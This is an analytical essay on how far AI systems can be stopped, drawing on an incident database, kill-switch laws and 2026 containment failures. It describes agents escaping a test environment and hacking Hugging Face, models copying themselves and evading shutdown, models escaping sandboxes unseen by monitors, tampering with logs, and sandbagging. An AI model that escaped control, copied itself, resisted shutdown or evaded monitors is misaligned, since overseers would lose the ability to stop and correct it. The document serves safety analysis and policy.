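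A system that learned from being corrected could also be easier to stop. The original MCAS responded to the Lion Air crew's twentieth correction exactly as it had to the first. In an invented example, a controller starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that its sensor is faulty, and pilots counter it 90% of the time when the sensor is faulty and 10% of the time when it is not. If each correction is independent evidence, it multiplies the odds of a fault by nine, so five corrections raise the probability of a fault to about 98%. Real corrections would not be fully independent. Boeing's engineers got much of the same benefit from a simpler rule that let the program act only once.

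## The record of deployed AI systems: who stopped them, and what prevented a stop

Knight Capital, Conficker and the 737 MAX are famous because they went so badly, so they are a poor guide to how often people fail to stop a harmful system. Perez looked at a much larger set of cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of alleged harms and near misses involving AI systems. His copy, from May 2026, contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his method and studied the other 1,400.

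Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified each incident without access to each other's answers. They recorded whether the AI system was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop had been feasible. Perez fixed these questions before the models began. Where the models disagreed, he decided the cases involving autonomous systems or physical harm himself and settled most of the others by rules he had registered in advance. He dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

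In 80% of these incidents, the models' answers matched on what had stopped the system, and in 60% they matched on whether a stop was feasible. Adjusted for chance, agreement was 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Matching answers could still be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed the answers in five.

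### How often anyone stopped the system

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. Companies chose to stop the system in 76 of the other 241, government agencies stopped it in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. An automatic cut-off inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32 incidents, less than 3% of the total.

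The 80% figure does not mean that most harmful AI systems are hard to stop. The database collects things that went wrong, so a system that someone switched off before it did damage is unlikely to appear in it. Many of the harms also happened too quickly for a later decision to interrupt them, as when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver.

Perez does not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete, but this rule is hard to apply consistently. He recorded no stop when a California shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one running into a small child, but he did record one when Uber suspended its testing after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Disagreements between the models have little effect on the overall figure, which is 83% among the 677 incidents that both coded identically and about 86% if the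 disputed cases are resolved the other way.

### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle. However, he counts a stop as possible even if it would have needed technology that nobody had built, which makes the finding less reassuring.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. Perez illustrates this failure with an escalator, which has no intelligence. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of one in a Massachusetts station and got caught in the steps. People walked past him and a marked stop button for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

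In the other 632 incidents, a stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 (80%) and technology in the remaining 126. COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend, is an example of missing authority. American courts kept using it for bail and sentencing after its inaccuracy and racial skew had been documented, and no institution had the job of suspending it.

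The missing element depended heavily on the type of harm. It was authority in 92% of economic, 90% of societal and 83% of informational harm cases, but in only 20% of physical harm cases.

Where a lack of authority prevented a stop, the owner could usually have switched the system off, but nobody else could make them do it. A defendant with an unfair risk score has no control over COMPAS, but the courts that use it do. These cases are therefore good evidence that narrow systems can go on doing harm against the wishes of the people they affect, but poor evidence that such systems escape human control altogether.

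The 80% share also depends on one of Perez's coding rules. He treated deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove them. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall to about 41%. Perez gives some reason to count them that way, since he accepts that reliably screening such content before publication is not technically feasible. His own check reclassifies only 78 cases and lowers the share to 68%.

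Of the 51 systems with technical gaps in cases of physical harm, 18 were chatbots and similar programs, mostly linked to self-harm or bad medical advice. Another 15 were vehicles and nine were robots. In Perez's view, the Tesla lacked a way to detect the lorry in time. But the car had a brake pedal, so another researcher might have said that the driver had a way to stop it and did not use it.

### Autonomy and resistance

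Perez also sorted the systems by how independently they acted. His figures, put together, give this breakdown:

| How the system worked | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but not used | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced an output or reacted to a momentary condition | 883 | 155 (18%) | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assisted a human decision | 210 | 48 (23%) | 103 | 34 | 25 |
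| Acted over many steps with little supervision | 120 | 38 (32%) | 47 | 5 | 30 |

People stopped the most autonomous systems nearly twice as often as the least autonomous ones. After controlling for the type of harm, the odds of a stop were about three times as high. Perez does not know whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because such machines are more dangerous. Permits might partly explain the difference. A driverless car needs a permit, which an agency can suspend, as California did with the company Pony.ai in 2021.

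In 47 of the 82 incidents in which an autonomous system kept going, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 35, what was missing was the technology to stop the system (30 incidents) or the authority to do so (5). Perez concludes that when nobody stopped an autonomous system, the means of stopping it was usually missing, but this is true only of those 35 incidents. The numbers are small, and Perez considers the autonomy ratings among his least reliable data. Still, the figures suggest that people's failure to act is at least as common a problem as the lack of a way to stop the system.

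Most of the autonomous systems in the technology column were narrow: 15 were vehicles and eight were robots. They lacked a way to stop in time, but they were not working against anyone. Among all 1,213 incidents, Perez found only two in which a system resisted being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers, despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Both incidents can be explained without a motive. The robotaxi, for example, may have had no suitable rule for a police stop.

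The record ends in May 2026, and most of the incidents are from recent years, when agents that could use a computer were still new. The rarity of resistance is therefore better evidence about past systems than about the ones companies are deploying now.

### Two models withdrawn in an evening

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw two of the world's most capable AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, at very short notice. It had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and run infrastructure.

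Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that an export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the public version had been available for only three days. An Axios headline that Perez cites gave the company's deadline as 90 minutes.

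The withdrawal was quick because all use of the models went through a service that Anthropic controlled. A company can stop such a model just by refusing requests to use it, even if the model sometimes carries on after written stop orders, as Fable 5 did in laboratory tests.

The withdrawal did not depend on any weakness in the models, so a company should be able to withdraw a narrow system that it hosts, such as a chess program or a fraud detector, at least as easily. But refusing new requests does not undo what a system has already done, such as sending messages or placing orders.

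The withdrawal was also easy in one respect, because many customers could switch to Anthropic's other models. If a hospital or a power company had depended on Fable 5 alone, withdrawing it at an evening's notice could have been dangerous. Anthropic still apologised for the disruption and objected to the order. It said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent legal process.

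Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method that worried the government. According to Perez, existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect how to restart it. An operator who does not know how or when a system can restart has good reason to hesitate before stopping it.

### Agents that left their test environment

A month later, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and set up a message board. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for developers to share AI models.

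METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor, describes a coordinated hack by AI agents that lasted several days. The hack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the program that scored the agents' tests worked. OpenAI's technical report likewise calls the break-in an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. The hack resembles the laboratory results in which models got around a shutdown to finish a task.

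Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Defenders can therefore protect their own systems without identifying the attacker. But Hugging Face could not switch off the agents, because they were running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could have, but it did not learn until four days later that the attack came from its own tests.

OpenAI found that agents had already communicated in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in its internal systems in early July. It also says that its product safeguards would have detected the later activity as unsafe. That is somewhat reassuring about its products, but less so about tests, where a developer may switch off safeguards on the models it knows least about.

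Perez treats the incident as evidence that AI systems now work against human control outside the laboratory. The agents did get around the barriers meant to contain them, but getting out of a test environment is different from resisting an order to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was among the most obedient in the ShutdownMod tests. A model that reliably stops when told to can still do damage before anyone knows to stop it.

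The incident is much weaker evidence about narrow systems than the June withdrawal is. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. If a very capable system can be switched off, a weaker one in the same position probably can be too, but the weaker one may be unable to break out even if the very capable one can. A system that was excellent at hacking and poor at most other things might also break out, but the incident doesn't show whether it could.

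LawAI (2026), a research institute on law and AI, notes that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, like OpenAI, announced serious failures to contain agents that summer. These organisations were looking for such failures and chose to disclose them, so other developers may have had failures that nobody reported.

### Stops that people resist or cannot order

Sometimes a system's users resist its shutdown. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to the older model's warm manner, and some compared losing it to losing a friend. After an outcry, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

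OpenAI could have switched GPT-4o off at any point, and eventually it did. The backlash from people who felt attached to the model made this harder, and it didn't require the model to plan anything. GPT-4o had broad abilities, but this kind of attachment probably depends on only a few of them. A companion app that was good only at friendly conversation might be just as hard for its owner to retire. If the app was bad for its users, a delay could harm them seriously, but the harm would be limited to those users.

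Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to Perez. They require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires an operator to end a conversation. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not become law, would have stopped a chatbot from replying after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange.

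No order can completely stop the use of an open-weight model, because many people have copies. If Fable 5's weights had been public, the June order would not have stopped people who had already downloaded them from running the model.

Courts and regulators can order a model deleted when a single company holds it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission found that Everalbum, a photo storage company, had trained a face-recognition system on users' photographs without proper consent, and ordered it to delete the data and the resulting models. Face recognition is a narrow ability, and deletion is the most complete way to stop a system. But the regulator had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. Perez points out that outsiders cannot easily confirm a deletion, because weights are quick to copy and further training can make a copy hard to recognise.

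Nobody has a list of the people who would have to swear such a statement for published weights. Authorities could instead act against the sites where people download models, much as European law makes search engines remove some links while the original pages stay online. None of the laws and policies Perez examined is directed at these sites. Removing a model from them would slow its spread but would not affect existing copies. Removal would work best within hours of publication, when the harm might not yet be apparent.

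An open-weight model that nobody can recall is not necessarily dangerous, since a copy does nothing unless someone runs it. Being unable to recall a model is worst when a few users can do a lot of harm with it, and even a very narrow model could allow this, for example by producing sexual deepfakes or finding flaws in software.

### Stop buttons in law

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping:

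| Law | What it provides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A stop button on high-risk systems; companies using them must suspend use; authorities can order withdrawal from the market | When there is reason to think a system presents a risk, or when it breaks the rules |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Heads of government agencies can request an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
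| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister can order a company to end a violation | After an investigation |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Companies must fix, suspend or recall a system; agencies can require suspension | A serious incident |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers must stop producing illegal content; regulators can suspend a service | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct violations |
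| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service; regulators can order a stop | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct violations |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content |

Only the EU AI Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law cover stopping a system in operation. The other laws cover stopping a service or a particular use of it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have policies for delaying or withholding dangerous models, but Perez found that none of these policies provides for halting a model that is already running.

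Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and that the system then "come to a halt in a safe state". The supplier must build in this ability, and the organisation that uses the system must assign someone to oversee it. The Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by purpose, such as hiring or lending, so the rule covers many narrow systems.

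The Act does not define a safe state, and no public authority has the power to press the stop button. Organisations that use a system must suspend it if they have reason to think that following the supplier's instructions may create a risk. But the supplier writes those instructions, and the organisations usually cannot inspect the model. A bank might notice that its lending program was rejecting an unusually high number of applicants without being able to tell whether the program was at fault.

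A single off switch may not be enough to stop an agent. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control these, and work stopped at one can continue at another. For instance, if the model's owner cuts off the model, instructions it has already issued may still be carried out. None of the forty instruments provides for stopping an agent at several of these places at once. A simple narrow system that runs on one machine avoids most of this problem.

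Perez would require each company involved to keep a working way to stop its part, and would let a public agency order an emergency halt. He also discusses proposals for chips that work only while someone keeps renewing their authorisation. A system running on such chips would stop if nobody acted, which would have helped in many of the incidents where a stop was available but unused. But a missed renewal could also shut down something important.

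The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, would go further than existing American law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut it down completely. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to take such steps, and they would have to preserve the model's weights and records.

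Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) reports that one trigger in the bill is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. That definition is far broader than Stix and colleagues', which requires more than a billion dollars of damage. A low threshold makes sense for a power meant to prevent a disaster, but the June dispute over Fable 5 shows how easily a government and a company can disagree about what counts as a serious risk.

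Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill's penalties would be up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and the EU's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are also in days. Reports may arrive soon enough to prevent a repeat, but Knight Capital's losses took 45 minutes and the Hugging Face break-in was over within days. In fast incidents, the company itself or an automatic safeguard would still have to stop the system.

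Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and a company offering one to others would need to have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Hardly any narrow system would qualify, and both COMPAS and the shopping-mall robot would fall far below these thresholds. The bill requires the department to update its coverage definitions every year, so its scope could change. In late November it was still in committee, although Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to a leadership post, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session.

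The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that preceded it. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The break-in began inside a test, and the model responsible for most of it had never been released.

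## How much ability a system needs to stay on against a determined effort to stop it

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could switch them off. To keep running anyway, they would have needed other computers, a way to pay for or take them, and a way to hide. Few systems in the incident record faced a determined effort to stop them, because the people who might have stopped them were slow, unaware of the problem or without authority. There is therefore much less evidence about whether a system could withstand such an effort than about whether it would try.

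### Six steps from the off switch to grave harm

A system that resisted being switched off and went on to do great harm would usually have to get through six steps:

| Step | What it depends on | Could a narrow system do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Affect the stop | Whether people have left the switch, or something that controls it, within reach | Yes |
| Act on it | A tendency to get past whatever interrupts the task | Yes |
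| Run somewhere else | The size of the program and access to another machine | Yes, if it is small |
| Pay for or take computing power | Money and accounts, or skill at breaking in | Possibly, if it is very good at hacking |
| Outlast a search | Hiding, and adapting to new countermeasures | Probably not for long |
| Do grave harm | What the system can reach | Yes, if people have already given it access |

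The A2C agent needed almost no ability to complete the first two steps in its grid. Running on another computer is harder, and depends on a system's size as well as its skill. A worm can run on almost any computer of the right type, but a language model with 123 billion parameters takes up about 246 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and needs expensive chips to run at a useful speed.

A model that a company hosts would also have to obtain its own weights. Without them, an agent's program might still copy itself to other machines and keep sending requests to the company's model. But Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that all of these copies stop working when the provider shuts down its server.

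A system that was excellent at hacking but poor at everything else might steal the computing power it needed. Buying it would require more skills, such as earning money and passing identity checks, unless a person helped.

Outlasting a search probably takes the broadest ability. The Conficker worm lasted for years, but it never faced a determined search of the machines it had infected. In such a search, defenders would write new fixes, cloud companies would close accounts and the police could seize computers. A narrow system might withstand one of these measures, but to stay on it would have to withstand all of them, as well as any that nobody had used before.

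The last step depends mostly on where people have put the system. A program that escaped onto a rented server would first have to gain access to something important.

These steps apply only to systems that stay on by resisting shutdown, not to ones like Knight's router that do their damage before anyone stops them.

### How the steps combine

The probabilities of the six steps multiply, like those of the three links from attempt to harm, as long as each one assumes that the system has passed the steps before it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system has a 90% chance at five of the steps and a 1% chance at the other one. Its chance of getting through them all is

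0.9⁵ × 0.01 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. With a 90% chance at all six steps it would be 53%. Making the system perfect at the five easy steps would raise its chance only from 0.6% to 1%, since a chain is never more likely than its least likely step. One very reliable barrier can therefore protect people from a system that is good at everything else, and one missing skill can make a narrow system fairly harmless.

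This arithmetic is easy to misuse. It is tempting to estimate each step separately, as an average over many systems, and then multiply the averages. That works only if passing one step says nothing about the chance of passing the next. Suppose that nine systems in ten are weak and pass each step 20% of the time, while one in ten is strong and passes each step 90% of the time. The average success rate at every step is then 27%, and multiplying the averages gives

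0.27⁶ ≈ 0.0004,

or about one in 2,600. The correct figure is

0.9 × 0.2⁶ + 0.1 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.053,

or about one in 19. The careless method is wrong by a factor of more than 100, because nearly all the successes come from the strong systems, which tend to pass every step.

General ability is one such shared cause, since the same planning and problem-solving skills help at every step. The skills of a narrow system are less closely linked. A program that is very good at breaking into computers may be bad at deceiving a bank, so its success at one step is weaker evidence that it will pass the next. A long chain of required steps is therefore more reassuring for narrow systems than for general ones. Careless defenders can also be a shared cause. A company that never reads its logs is likely to miss an escape, the copying that follows and the unusual bill at the end of the month, whatever kind of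 system is responsible.

### Tests of self-copying

Researchers have tested the middle steps more than the last two. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench, which breaks self-copying into separate skills, such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model succeeded less than 5% of the time in early 2023, and two models succeeded more than 60% by summer 2025.

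The best models did well at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and keep their access to them. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several stages in a row without anyone noticing. A 60% average over separate tasks is also different from a 60% chance of finishing the whole job. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would finish all four about 13% of the time.

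AISI adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try. It had no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to copy themselves. Models might also do badly on purpose, which some can do when told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests for signs of this and found no model reasoning about intending to underperform, though it accepts that its methods could have missed some cases.

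These scores are now more than a year old. In 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that pace, models in December 2026 could complete tasks about four times as long as models could in summer 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

Two studies from Fudan University in Shanghai reached more alarming conclusions. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) found that two language models copied themselves in more than half of their trials. Pan and colleagues then tested 32 systems ten times each, most of them built on models that anyone can download. They counted a trial as a success if a separate copy was running on another machine and responding to requests. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with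 14 billion parameters, which can run on a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion.

The main criticism of these studies is that the set-up gave the systems much of what they would have to obtain on their own outside the laboratory. The researchers told each system to copy itself, but not how to do it. They defined the target as a machine that the system had access to, and used a virtual machine on their own server. The models' weights were available to copy, computing power was free, and nobody was trying to stop the copying. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about the third step in the chain but little about the fourth and fifth.

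Pan and colleagues also describe cases in which a system avoided being shut down, but they had instructed it to do so, so these cases test ability rather than inclination. In another scenario, a system working on something else found out that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without an explicit instruction. This is more worrying, and it conflicts with AISI's finding that models do not copy themselves spontaneously. But the scenario gave the system a long-term goal that a shutdown would interfere with, so it resembles the tests in which models got past a shutdown to finish a task.

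OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier reported that their own models could complete only a few of the key sub-tasks involved in copying themselves. Pan and colleagues note that the companies published little about the software that connected their models to tools, which makes the results hard to compare. Better software can make the same model much more capable, so a poor result is only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

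In the Fudan study, only models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a broad test of ability, copied themselves. Success correlated most strongly with skill in reasoning, language and following instructions, so general ability evidently helps a language model to copy itself. But the smallest successful models were weak even by the standards of early 2025, so the necessary level is far below general intelligence. All 32 systems tested were built on general-purpose language models, and computer worms had been copying themselves for decades without any of these skills.

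### Staying unnoticed

To outlast a search, a system has to avoid leaving evidence or stop people from reading it. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, judges that current systems are still relatively bad at this. The agents in the 2026 incidents left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and in computer logs. In one case he cites, OpenAI's monitoring system took at most 15 minutes to flag an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI did not end the run for another two and a half hours.

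Rein warns that logs help only if the agent cannot tamper with them. He thinks developers should protect the software that records and displays an agent's actions as carefully as any other security system. Such tampering may take only a narrow skill. A system that could alter one crucial log might hide from people far more intelligent than it, at least until they compared that log with another record.

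AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Developers commonly use one language model to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. If a model can plan without writing the plan down, the monitor has less to read.

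*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models do this without being asked.

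In another test, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. An unnamed newer model did so in 32%. The tested version of Mythos 5.2 had its safeguards switched off, but it still refused to try in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped the weakest one without setting off an alarm in about 16% of all its runs there.

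These results show that a model can sometimes get past a single monitor at a single weak barrier, but the monitor caught nearly every attempt when escape required the most complex series of actions. A search also gives defenders many chances to catch a system. If each attempt were independent, a system with a 45% chance of getting past a monitor once would have only a 2% chance of doing so five times in a row. The attempts would probably not be independent, because a monitor that misses a trick once may well keep missing it until a person works out what is wrong and changes the monitor.

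AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stresses that oversight matters because developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. AISI thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. Losing the ability to read it is mainly a problem for language models, since a program that schedules a factory produces no written reasoning.

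### Why reviewers judge the present risk to be low

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models whose goals conflict with what people want, is low. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or skill at doing harmful things without people noticing. It also claims that serious misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong, including that abilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

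Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

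The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The conclusion is reassuring about the models it covers, but it rests on their limited capabilities, so it has to be reassessed whenever capabilities improve, as they did when Anthropic released stronger models in November.

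Anthropic's models might also help produce their own successors more quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which was based on much more private data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. If so, limited ability could keep people safe for less time than past progress suggests.

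The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. According to a summary by the security association ASIS, some experts call such an outcome implausible, while others consider it likely enough to matter. The report also cautions against relying too heavily on tests that find no problems, because testers with limited time or access often miss faults.

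These assessments are indirectly encouraging about narrow systems. If some of the most capable general models are still too limited to cause a catastrophe by escaping control, a narrow system that is worse at almost everything should usually be less likely to cause one. The exception would be a system far better than those models at the few skills that matter, above all hacking. But the reviewers judged misaligned models from one company, so their conclusion does not cover ordinary malfunctions.

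### Whether ordinary safeguards are enough

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think people can keep control of even very capable AI with methods that mostly exist already. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, because even a highly skilled system controls money, machinery or institutions only if people hand these over or fail to guard them. Companies can give each program only the permissions it needs, audit its work, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to trust a system with important jobs only after it has proved reliable in minor ones.

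In terms of the six steps, Stix and colleagues argue that people can make several of them unlikely without knowing anything about the system's goals. The argument is especially persuasive for narrow systems, which need few permissions. A program that sets prices, for example, doesn't need a command line. Stix and colleagues also recommend giving systems only the permissions their tasks require, which would limit the harm from ordinary malfunctions too.

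Layers of protection help too. Three safeguards that each miss one failure in ten would together miss one in 1,000, if each misses failures independently of the others. But three monitors built on the same language model might all miss the same failure.

AISI used ordinary safeguards to respond to an incident in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI paused its riskiest tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, and that it was able to resume most of its work by October. People regained control easily and learned from the failure,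 but one of the most expert organisations in the field adopted these standard precautions only after something had gone wrong.

Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology makes a related objection in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026). Verma argues that laboratories quickly locked systems down after the break-outs of summer 2026, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. An automatic shutoff works only if something detects the problem, and AISI's monitoring results suggest that detection is becoming harder for the most capable agents.

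A more basic reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that defences differ enormously between targets. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get around one model's safeguards against misuse as the other's. The difference came mostly from how much work the developers had put into the safeguards, and hardly at all from how capable the models were. Users can remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download.

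How much ability a system needs depends partly on whether it can choose among many targets. A system that needs somewhere to run can use whichever machine is worst defended. If it tried 10,000 neglected servers with a one in 1,000 chance of getting into each, it would get into about ten on average, and almost certainly at least one. To black out a city, it would have to get into the particular computers that control that city's electricity. If its chance there was also one in 1,000, the 10,000 neglected servers elsewhere would not improve that chance much.

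Ordinary safeguards are therefore much more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to ensure that people can remove every copy of a troublesome program. The Conficker worm fits this pattern, and it also shows a weakness in relying on normal incentives. A power company has good reason to protect its control room, but the owner of a neglected server loses little when somebody else's program runs there unnoticed.
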